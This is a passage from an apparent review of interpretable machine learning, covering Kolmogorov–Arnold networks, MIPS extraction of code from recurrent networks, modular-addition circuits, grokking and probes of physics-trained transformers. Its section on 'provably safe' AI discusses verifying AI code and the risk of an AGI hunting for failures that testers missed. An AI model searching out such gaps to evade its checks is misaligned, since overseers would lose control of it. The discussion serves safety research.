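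Splitting a network also doesn't ensure that each part does its intended job. In *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems*, Seabourne and Cicirello (2026) model machines with one network for energy and another for friction. If the friction network can output any force, its output may include part of the force of gravity, and a formula for friction would then be wrong even if the predictions were right. They prevent this by building the friction network so that its force always removes energy from a moving machine and is zero when the machine is at rest. From a network trained on a real industrial robot with six joints, they extracted formulas that kept most of its accuracy. The design can't represent some real friction, such as friction that depends on the machine's earlier motion.

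### Curves on the connections

In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the network's basic components instead. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each neuron applies the same fixed nonlinear operation. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection applies its own learned curve, and the nodes only add. Every curve has one input and one output, so a person can plot it.

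The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be written with addition and functions of one variable. For two variables, five terms are enough:

$$f(x,y)=\sum_{q=1}^{5}g_q\big(a_q(x)+b_q(y)\big),$$

where every $a_q$, $b_q$ and $g_q$ is a curve with one input. Each further variable adds two terms.

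The theorem has limited practical use because the curves it requires can be too jagged for any network to learn. Liu and colleagues instead use smooth curves, made of short cubic pieces joined together, and allow any number of layers. The theorem's guarantee no longer applies, so they rely on the assumption that the functions scientists care about are mostly smooth and built in simple stages, much as Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick had argued about physics.

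Multiplication shows how such a network works. A KAN can't multiply directly, but it can use

$$xy=\frac{(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2}{2}.$$

Liu and colleagues trained a network on examples of multiplication and found that it computed $xy$ with six curves. Two straight lines carry $x$ and $y$ to one middle node, which adds them to get $x+y$. Two parabolas carry them to another, which gets $x^2+y^2$. The output node subtracts half of the second value from half the square of the first. If $x=3$ and $y=4$, the middle nodes hold 7 and 25, and the output is $24.5-12.5=12$.

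In *KAN 2.0* (2024), Liu, Tegmark and others trained a KAN on the same task and got a different arrangement, based on $\big((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\big)/4$. The two networks compute the same function by different steps, and their curves show which steps each one uses. AI Feynman would return $xy$ for both. The formula read from a small KAN can therefore describe the mechanism as well as the function. Somebody still has to recognise multiplication in those parabolas, which *KAN 2.0* describes as "far from obvious", so it adds nodes that multiply.

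### Pruning the network and naming the curves

A researcher usually doesn't know how many nodes a problem needs, so Liu and colleagues start with too many and train with a penalty that favours a few strong curves over many weak ones. They then delete any node whose strongest incoming or outgoing curve has an average size below 0.01.

The program next names each remaining curve by trying functions $f$ from a list, such as sine, logarithm and square, and looking for constants that make $c\,f(ax+b)+d$ match the curve. The user accepts a suggestion or picks another function, and training continues, changing only the constants. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that standard KANs become formulas only in this later step.

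A network trained on data from $e^{\sin(\pi x)+y^2}$ shrank from five middle nodes to one, leaving three curves that looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After each curve was labeled with its function and the network was retrained, the program printed $1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}$. The network is now this formula, so there is no gap between the two like the one in the dark-matter experiment.

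A curve can't be named from the list of simple functions when it represents a complicated formula. In one test in *KAN 2.0*, a curve represented the energy of a fast-moving particle, $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}-1$, and the list contained nothing like it. The researchers had to train a second small KAN on that curve, with its first operation set to squaring.

### How readable were the results?

Liu and colleagues' best-known example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that stay the same however you pull the knot. A Google DeepMind team had trained a network with about 300,000 parameters to predict one invariant, the signature, from 17 others with 78.0% accuracy. A KAN with about 200 parameters and one middle node reached 81.6%, and its strongest curves showed at a glance which few inputs mattered.

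Getting a formula was harder. The DeepMind team's mathematicians had found a simple ratio that gives the correct signature in 83.1% of cases. The best formula the KAN procedure produced automatically was correct in 84.0%, but it nests sines, tangents and exponentials and contains more than 20 fitted decimals. Liu and colleagues obtained something close to the mathematicians' ratio only after assuming that the answer was one polynomial divided by another. They write that they "have not discovered anything new yet" in a wider search for relations among the invariants.

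An example from physics had a similar outcome. In a model of electrons in an irregular material, the boundary between electrons that spread out and electrons that stay trapped is $\alpha E+2\lambda-2=0$. The KAN's formula, divided through so that the first term matches, is

$$\alpha E+2.14\lambda-2.59+0.07E^2+0.03E+0.17\alpha^2+0.04\alpha=0.$$

It classifies 99.0% of cases correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that a scientist could cross out the small terms and round the rest, but 2.59 does not round to 2, so this would fail by the standard of exact recovery.

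*KAN 2.0* responds to such cases by calling the earlier emphasis on formulas too narrow. It argues that in chemistry or biology it may be enough to know which variables matter and how they group together. One of its tools finds these groupings with gradient tests much like those of AI Feynman 2.0. On simple examples, the tool worked equally well on ordinary networks, so finding such groupings does not require a KAN.

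### Comparisons at equal size and equal computing

Liu and colleagues also claimed that KANs were more accurate than ordinary networks. In theory, if a function has a smooth representation of the right kind, doubling the number of pieces in each curve cuts the error by a factor of 16, however many inputs there are. In their experiments, KANs beat ordinary networks with the same number of parameters on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics. On equations from the Feynman database, the two did about equally well, and KANs took roughly ten times as long to train.

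A KAN can require far more computation than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. The formulas in *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) give one parameter and two arithmetic operations for each connection in an ordinary network, and nine parameters and 204 operations, or about 23 per parameter, for each connection in a KAN with three-piece cubic curves. *PowerMLP* (2024) similarly estimates more than 20 operations per parameter for KANs and fewer than two for ordinary networks.

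Yu and colleagues compared KANs with ordinary networks, first with equal parameters and then with equal operations. Ordinary networks did better on six of eight general machine-learning data sets, all eight image sets and both audio sets. KANs fit seven of eight formulas better with equal parameters, but with equal operations they won on only two and lost on one. When the researchers gave ordinary networks learnable curves in place of the fixed nonlinear operation, they matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas. The advantage seems to come from having learnable curves, not from putting them on the connections.

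They also tested whether KANs retain what they have learned when trained on something new. Liu and colleagues had shown that a KAN could learn five bumps in a curve one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. In a harder test, with handwritten digits in three batches, KANs scored 0% on the first two batches after learning the third, while an ordinary network of the same size still scored 74% and 65%.

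In the revised version of their paper, Liu and colleagues limit their claims to "small-scale AI + Science tasks" and describe slow training as an engineering problem that they had not tried hard to solve. They also correct the knot result, noting that another group had reached 80% with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters. The KAN's small size therefore showed that the problem was easy. None of these comparisons measured readability, which is now the main reason to choose a KAN.

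### Giving neurons a place in space

Brain-inspired modular training changes the connections between neurons but not the neurons themselves. It assigns each neuron a position, penalises long connections during training, and swaps the positions of neurons when that shortens the connections without changing what the network computes. Neurons that work together should end up next to each other, so that a person can recognise them as a unit.

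*KAN 2.0* borrows the swapping step and tests it on two small problems. In one, ten input bits form five pairs, and each of five outputs indicates whether the bits in its pair differ. Swapping separated both a KAN and an ordinary network into independent parts. In the other, nine bits form three groups of three, and the output is the majority of the three groups' majority values. The KAN's diagram showed this structure, but the ordinary network's overall organisation stayed unclear even after swapping. A clear diagram shows which parts belong together but doesn't give a formula for what they do.

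### How large can a readable network be?

KANs remain popular with researchers who want equations. *SW-KAN* (2026) still lists among their advantages that people can inspect the curves directly and extract formulas from them. The KANs used for this tend to be tiny. The knot classifier had 31 curves, and the KAN used to look for laws of motion in *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) has 20.

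One reason is the amount of computation KANs need. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared KANs with ordinary networks on 12 tables of data. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters. They took more than 30 seconds to train on every table, while the ordinary networks rarely needed more than five. The KANs also often took over 100 milliseconds to give an answer that an ordinary network gave in three. *seqKAN* (2025) concludes that a KAN is a practical alternative only when it can do the job with far fewer and narrower layers.

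In the test with handwritten digits, Yu and colleagues trained some larger KANs, with about 400,000 parameters. Their settings allowed at most 28 parameters per curve, so such a network has more than 10,000 curves, and plots of them all would be little easier to understand than a list of weights. Much smaller KANs can also be hard to read. *KAN 2.0* describes one with 100 inputs as too dense to interpret until pruning has removed all but the five most important inputs. Pruning worked there because the researchers had chosen a function in which each input counts half as much as the one before. If all 100 had mattered equally, there would have been no unimportant inputs to remove.

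## Can a network's learned algorithm be turned into code and checked?

Researchers can read a formula off a small KAN because they built its parts to be readable. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) start from a more ordinary kind of network and try to recover what it has learned as a short Python program. Their method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), doesn't require anyone to inspect the network. Verification software can then try to prove the program correct for every possible input, which was one of the aims of Tegmark's "intelligible intelligence".

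### From a trained network to a Python program

MIPS uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. When item $x_i$ arrives, the network updates its memory $h$ and produces an output $y_i$:

$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small feedforward networks. To compute a running total, for example, the network only has to remember the total so far.

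The program first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. It tries larger and larger networks, training each size from five random starting points, until one gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right. It then searches for a smaller one that also gets them all right. Sixteen of the 62 tasks in the study needed a memory of one number, and the most demanding needed 81.

The weights of these small networks still look random, partly because of a symmetry. Multiplying the memory by any invertible matrix and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate leaves the outputs unchanged. Training produces one of these equivalent networks by chance, so MIPS looks for a simpler one. It chooses a matrix that makes the numbers in memory affect one another as little as possible, removes unnecessary constants, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. When the task was to add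 the last five numbers, skipping these simplifications gave a program full of lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, the program kept the last five numbers in five variables, moved each along one place when a new number arrived, and added them up.

MIPS then converts the memory into whole numbers or bits. Suppose the memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so each value is $1.5k+0.2$ with $k=1$, 2, 4 or 5, and the program can store $k$ instead. When the memory holds several numbers, its values often form a slanted grid, and MIPS finds the spacing with a similar calculation on areas or volumes. Real values are noisy, so MIPS tries many tolerances and keeps the grid with the shortest description length.

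In the network that adds binary numbers, the memory values formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. Which cluster stands for which pair of bits isn't known in advance, so MIPS tries all 24 possibilities and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. For three bits there are 40,320 possibilities, and for four bits about 21 trillion.

At this point $f$ and $g$ are just tables that list an output for each input, and MIPS looks for formulas that reproduce them. It tries logical expressions for bits and linear rules for whole numbers. If no linear rule fits, it uses AI Feynman's brute-force search on strings of up to six symbols. For binary addition it found

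$$y=b\oplus s\oplus t,\qquad b_{\rm next}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b+s+t>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the next digits of the two numbers, and $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method children learn at school, and $b$ is the carry. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the program starts from the right. The first column gives 0 and carries 1, the second does the same, and the third gives 1, so the answer is 100, or 4.

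Because the variables come from the network's memory, the program describes part of the network's mechanism, which is what it stores from one step to the next. Some programs preserve quirks of the network. The one for running totals starts at 884, subtracts each new number, and outputs 884 minus the stored value. But the formula for each update only matches the inputs and outputs of $f$ and doesn't show how the layers inside $f$ do the calculation.

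### Which tasks it solved

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. In the published version, Michaud and colleagues list which part of MIPS was responsible for each task, which gives these totals:

| Kind of rule | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
| Logical (bits) | 15 | 10 |
| Other formulas for whole numbers | 27 | 5 |
| Outside the method's scope | 2 | 0 |

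Linear rules are the easiest to extract, and they account for more than half the successes. AI Feynman's search caused the third group of failures, which were on running maximums and minimums and on addition in bases 3 to 7. For the task $|{\rm current}|-|{\rm previous}|$, the failure came from noise, which put a few wrong integers into the table. A person could still have spotted the rule, but the search needs a formula that matches exactly. MIPS also failed on the tasks of finding the most common number so far, because it assumes that the memory has a limited number of distinct states, and the network stored a continuously varying quantity.

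Michaud and colleagues dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate measures only extraction. They also wrote the tasks by hand, so the results don't show that MIPS can find an algorithm nobody knows, though the researchers hope it eventually might.

GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 missed, GPT-4 solved 11 that MIPS missed, and neither solved the other 19. The two had very different information to work from, since GPT-4 saw one short worked example in each of three attempts, while the networks MIPS analyzed trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Current language models are also far better at writing code than GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

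### Proving that the adder adds

Michaud and colleagues also translated one program, the binary adder, by hand into Dafny, a programming language in which the user states what a program must do and software tries to prove that the program always does it. After they added hints about what stays true at each step, Dafny proved that the program's output equals the true sum.

Michaud and colleagues write that the proof covers any binary numbers, but the code in their appendix requires both numbers to have exactly ten digits. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could try them all. The proof is still useful as a demonstration, because the same technique can cover cases too numerous to try. The proof applies only to the extracted program, and the network might still make a mistake on a pair that wasn't tested.

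### How a network adds on a circle

MIPS failed on the task of keeping a running total modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, though it succeeded for modulo 3. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. People have had more success than MIPS in working out how networks do modular addition.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that added numbers modulo 113. The network learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, to represent each input. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings place the inputs around circles. On each circle, the number $a$ has the coordinates

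$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

where the whole number $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network then uses identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$

to rotate by $a$ and then by $b$. It gives each possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

One circle isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. With $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. The network used five circles and added up their scores, and the right answer got the highest total because only it scored high on all five.

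Several tests support this account. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with that sum slightly improved the predictions. When the researchers removed the five cosines' frequencies from the network, it did no better than chance, whereas removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also use a few such waves for modular addition. This may explain some of MIPS's failures, because five or seven points evenly spaced around a circle don't fit on any grid. It can't explain all of them, since four or six points do fit. Analysis by hand also has limits. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other modular operations are harder to analyse exactly, because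 some have no known algorithm of this kind.

### Same answers, different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn modular addition in more than one way. They trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, which added angles as Nanda's had, a method they call the Clock algorithm. In the other, they held constant the attention mechanism, which a transformer can use to multiply numbers together. That network also placed its inputs on circles but used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

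The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line that runs through the centre from 12:30 to 6:30. So does the midpoint of 5 and 8, and both pairs add up to 1 o'clock. Every sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the midpoint's line, like locating a piece of pepperoni in a sliced pizza. Instead of multiplication, this uses absolute values, which simple nonlinear operations can compute easily.

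The method has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network got all of them right with three.

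For each circle, the two algorithms give answer $c$ the scores

$$Q_{\rm Clock}=\cos w(a+b-c),$$
$$Q_{\rm Pizza}=\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor makes the Pizza network less confident when its inputs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the network to one circle at a time, the second formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the first explained about 75%.

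As with the two KANs that multiplied by different steps, a method that looks only at final answers would find the same rule for both networks, here $a+b$ modulo 59. That rule doesn't show that one network is weaker on opposite numbers, but the full set of scores does. Input-output methods can therefore sometimes detect a change of mechanism if they have more than the final answers, though they would still need a reason to look for this particular pattern.

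Small changes in a network's width or attention could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others didn't use circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks nevertheless share a more abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and together the groups leave only one. This is similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 14 is uniquely determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

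### Why the right answers can come late

Networks that learn modular addition often show grokking. They memorise their training examples early, do badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of all possible sums. It soon got these right, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to become accurate on the rest. The circular algorithm had been growing stronger well before then, and accuracy jumped when a training rule that shrinks weights removed the memorised answers.

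In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) use an effective theory, a simplified description from physics that leaves out most of the details, to explain when generalisation is possible. Their network adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the total to a decoder, which gives the answer. Suppose it has learned that $6+8=14$. If the embeddings of 5 and 9 add up to the same total as those of 6 and 8, the decoder will also give 14 for $5+9$, even if that sum was not in the training data. The theory treats training as a force that pulls embeddings into such arrangements. For the numbers 0 to 9, it predicted that the network would need about 40% of the possible sums before the data forced the embeddings into an evenly spaced line, and experiments matched this prediction.

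The theory also predicted that more data would shorten the delay, though it didn't match the exact times. The delay depended on the training settings too, and better settings could remove it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes a theory of how the waves arise from random weights in two-layer networks. However, learned representations may not fully explain grokking. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) examines grokking in other kinds of model and notes that no existing theory would explain it in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that doesn't build up layers of features.

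### The case for provably safe AI

Testing a network on new examples can expose one that has only memorised its training data, but it can't rule out failure on an input nobody tried. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that this makes testing inadequate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Such a system, or a malicious person using it, might search for exactly the failures testers had missed. They propose running powerful AI only as code that comes with a proof of its safety. Five months later, Michaud and colleagues presented MIPS as a "modest first step" towards automating part of this plan.

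The argument starts from the idea that no system, however intelligent, can do something provably impossible. Proofs are much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. People would have to understand the specification, which states what the code must and must not do, and the checker, but not the AI or even the proof. An AI that nobody trusts could then look for the proof.

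Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy to verify directly, so they propose replacing them with ordinary code. They argue that this needn't reduce performance, because differentiability helps only during training. An AI could write the replacement code itself, or another AI could extract it from the network, as MIPS does on a small scale. Secure hardware would then run only code that had a valid proof, so nobody could bypass the rules by running a different model.

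They call this the only path to controllable AGI, and base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is correct in principle for a fully described computer with a finite number of states, since checking every state would amount to a proof. But checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe, so failing to find a proof doesn't mean that a system is unsafe. The conclusion is weaker still for the physical world, because if the axioms describe the world incompletely, the situation in which safety fails may be one that could never occur.

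### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

It is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but nobody knows how to specify "don't harm humans" with the same precision. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proofs would already bring large benefits in areas such as cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write. This is a good reason to verify more software, but they also want guarantees that an AGI never lies and never invents a bioweapon, which would require exact definitions of a lie and a bioweapon.

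Even with a definition, a proof about code applies to the world only if the code contains an accurate model of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any order without a proof that it is safe. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would take "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what much of human RNA does, and predicting the effects of a new molecule from first principles would require quantum chemistry on an enormous scale. For comparison, a leading simulation in 2022 followed one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

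One reply is that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers can design new machines to be easy to verify. The second point is more persuasive, but it applies only to things engineers can design, such as a lock, and not to the human body that a virus infects. Even someone who knows the laws would need the exact state of that body and enough computing power to predict what happens to it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list bounding the errors in a model of a physical device as an unsolved problem.

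Existing uses of formal verification focus on code and system design. Engineers used it to check the design of a computer system that guided the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. The check could rule out certain design errors, but not a broken component or an unexpected feature of the Martian surface.

### Can extraction keep up?

A trained network is already code, in the sense that a short program can carry out its multiplications, but verification requires the extracted code to have an understandable structure. There may be no short program of that kind for recognising a cat or writing an essay. The argument about differentiability shows that a function can be run without a network, but the alternatives may not be simple.

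MIPS gives only limited grounds for optimism here. It solved few of the nonlinear tasks involving whole numbers, and its largest network had a memory of 81 numbers, while a language model such as OLMo2 32B uses thousands for each token in every layer. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to automate the work, and point out that most researchers had expected systems like GPT-4 to take decades. They concede that an AI might need to reach AGI before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, by which time it might be too late. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI tools for writing verified software but doubts that verified code could be a competitive replacement for general-purpose AI.

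Progress since 2023 has been uneven. Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon transform theorem proving. AI systems now prove difficult theorems in a form that a computer can check. This also helps with their other route, in which an AI writes new code along with its proof, so nobody has to extract anything from a network. The resulting program can be trustworthy even if nobody understands the AI that wrote it, but the proof doesn't guarantee anything about what that AI will do next.

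In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses the binary adder as a toy example of extracting a learned algorithm and then verifying it with a proof. He argues that AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. A quantitative bound could be a limit on the probability of harm, which is a weaker demand than proof that harm is impossible. The comparison with drugs suits this weaker demand better, because regulators approve drugs on the evidence of clinical trials. In a framework published in 2024, David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro and others also ask for quantitative guarantees, but they say that these hold only relative to a mathematical model of the world, so someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough.

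## Does a network that predicts motion contain the law behind it?

Kepler could predict where Mars would be without knowing why it moved in an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipse with a force that also accounts for the tides and for falling objects. A neural network that predicts orbits well could have learned only the shape of the orbits, or also the force that explains them. Researchers worked out how small networks do modular addition by studying their internal computations. They can study networks trained on physical data the same way, and there they also know which law to look for.

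### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token, so the network predicted a planet's next position much as a language model predicts the next word. Its $R^2$ was above 0.9999 on systems it had not seen. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

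To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on a new task). A network that already keeps track of masses, positions and velocities should need only a few examples to learn a simple function of them. The researchers made 100 small data sets, each with answers given by a different function of this kind, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. They then compared the copies' answers on new orbits. The copies should have given similar answers for orbits in similar physical states, but they often didn't, and they often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

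They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the sun's pull, which by Newton's law is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance. They ran the formula-search program PySR on five random samples of 1,000 predictions. It returned five different formulas, including

$$F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\sin\!\left(r+8569.2+\tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

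None of the five formulas contained both masses and the distance, and three left out the distance. The same search returned Newton's law all five times when run on predictions from a very simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself did not cause the errors.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But the five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. A simpler reading is that no short formula describes that function, so each search produced a different poor approximation.

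The force on a light planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit hardly does, so the network could not work out the mass from the orbit. This might make the task unfair, so the researchers included two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search then gave $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong.

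Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead keep little more information than they need to predict the next step. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one.

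### Kepler's solution and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to the network's design. Part of the problem was the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team released, using a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, with the weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. The best match to the true coordinates had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. In the network's internal map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clumps, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. They also fitted a formula to smaller tests with sine waves, which predicts that ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good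 map.

They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the inputs during training taught the networks to recover from such errors. The networks then predicted orbits more accurately than the versions that used bins.

Even these networks did not represent the force precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how far back they could look. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

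$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun. When the network could see only two positions, a probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.999. When it could see 100, the figure fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. A long memory apparently led the network to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have done. That version also made better long-range predictions, which the researchers attribute to its being less sensitive to noise.

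This result shows that a transformer can represent the force of gravity accurately, so the earlier failure doesn't reflect a general limit of transformers. The result doesn't show that a transformer would arrive at Newton's law unaided, because the researchers chose two positions knowing that the law needs two. Their task was also easier, since each system had one planet and every sun had the same mass. If the suns had different masses, as in Vafa's data, the network would need at least three positions to determine the strength of the pull.

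Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not extract a formula, and that a probe can find only what someone thinks to look for. They speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Their evidence for the two kinds of solution comes from probes, whereas Vafa's team tested how a network behaved on a new task, so a network might pass one test and fail the other.

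### Information that is present but unused

A pendulum's angle and speed determine its energy. If a network's activations contain the angle and speed in a rich enough form, a probe can recover the energy from them, even if no later step in the network depends on it. To find out whether the network uses the energy, researchers have to change the value inside the network and see what happens to the output.

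Suppose a probe finds that energy increases along a direction $\hat u$ in the activations, where $\hat u$ has length 1. The researcher takes the activations $h(s)$ for one state of the pendulum and replaces only the part along $\hat u$ with the corresponding part from another state $s'$:

$$h_{\rm new}=h(s)+\hat u\,\big[\hat u\cdot h(s')-\hat u\cdot h(s)\big].$$

The rest of the network then runs as usual. For example, if the first number encodes energy, the original activations are $(3,1)$, and those from the other state are $(5,4)$, the new activations are $(5,1)$. If the later layers use only the second number, the output stays the same, no matter how accurately the first number encodes energy.

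Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, applied this test to small networks trained to predict the next state of a physical system and to Poseidon-B, a published fluid-dynamics network with 158 million parameters. Across many pairs of states, they correlated the difference in a conserved quantity with the change in the network's prediction. They then froze the network, trained a small extra output to estimate the conserved quantity from the same activations, and repeated the test on that output.

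| System | Quantity | Probe's $R^2$ | Effect on next-state prediction | Effect on the extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Body pulled towards a centre | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Poseidon-B | kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

They conclude that a network's training objective determines whether it uses a conserved quantity. This is plausible, because the next state of a pendulum follows from its angle and speed, so a network can predict it without calculating the energy.

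The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network output trained to give the energy will naturally depend on it. The output's response confirms that the intervention can detect when the energy is being used, but the original network has not changed. Comparing two separately trained networks supports the conclusion better. For a vibrating wave, a probe recovered the energy with an $R^2$ of 0.99 from a network trained to predict the energy, but only 0.13 from one trained to predict the next state.

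The near-zero correlations are also less conclusive than they seem. A pendulum with more energy swings faster, so its next angle is larger if it is moving one way and smaller if it is moving the other. A network that used energy could therefore respond strongly when its encoded energy was changed, but the opposite responses would cancel out in the correlation. The network could also hold several copies of the energy, so changing one would leave the others intact. However, Liao and Cao got the same result for the pendulum when they replaced up to 16 directions at once. They also report a correlation of −1.02 for momentum in another system. No correlation can be below −1, so at least one of their figures must measure something else.

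The distinction can matter in practice. Liao and Cao examined 12 networks trained on data where either the proper solution or a misleading shortcut would work. A probe found the relevant quantity perfectly in all 12, but six had relied on the shortcut. Those six fell to 14% accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer worked, while the other six scored 100%. The difference between the two intervention measurements separated the groups and had a 0.97 correlation with accuracy. Because the groups were so distinct, that correlation is weak evidence of how well the measure would rank less extreme cases.

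### A network that follows the Doppler law

Radar measures speed through the Doppler effect. A wave that bounces off an approaching person returns at a higher frequency, and the shift is

$$f=\frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the person's speed towards the radar and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, studied a small transformer that predicts the radar signal of a walking person from the recorded positions of 53 markers on the body. Its training data contained neither speeds nor a separate value for the frequency shift.

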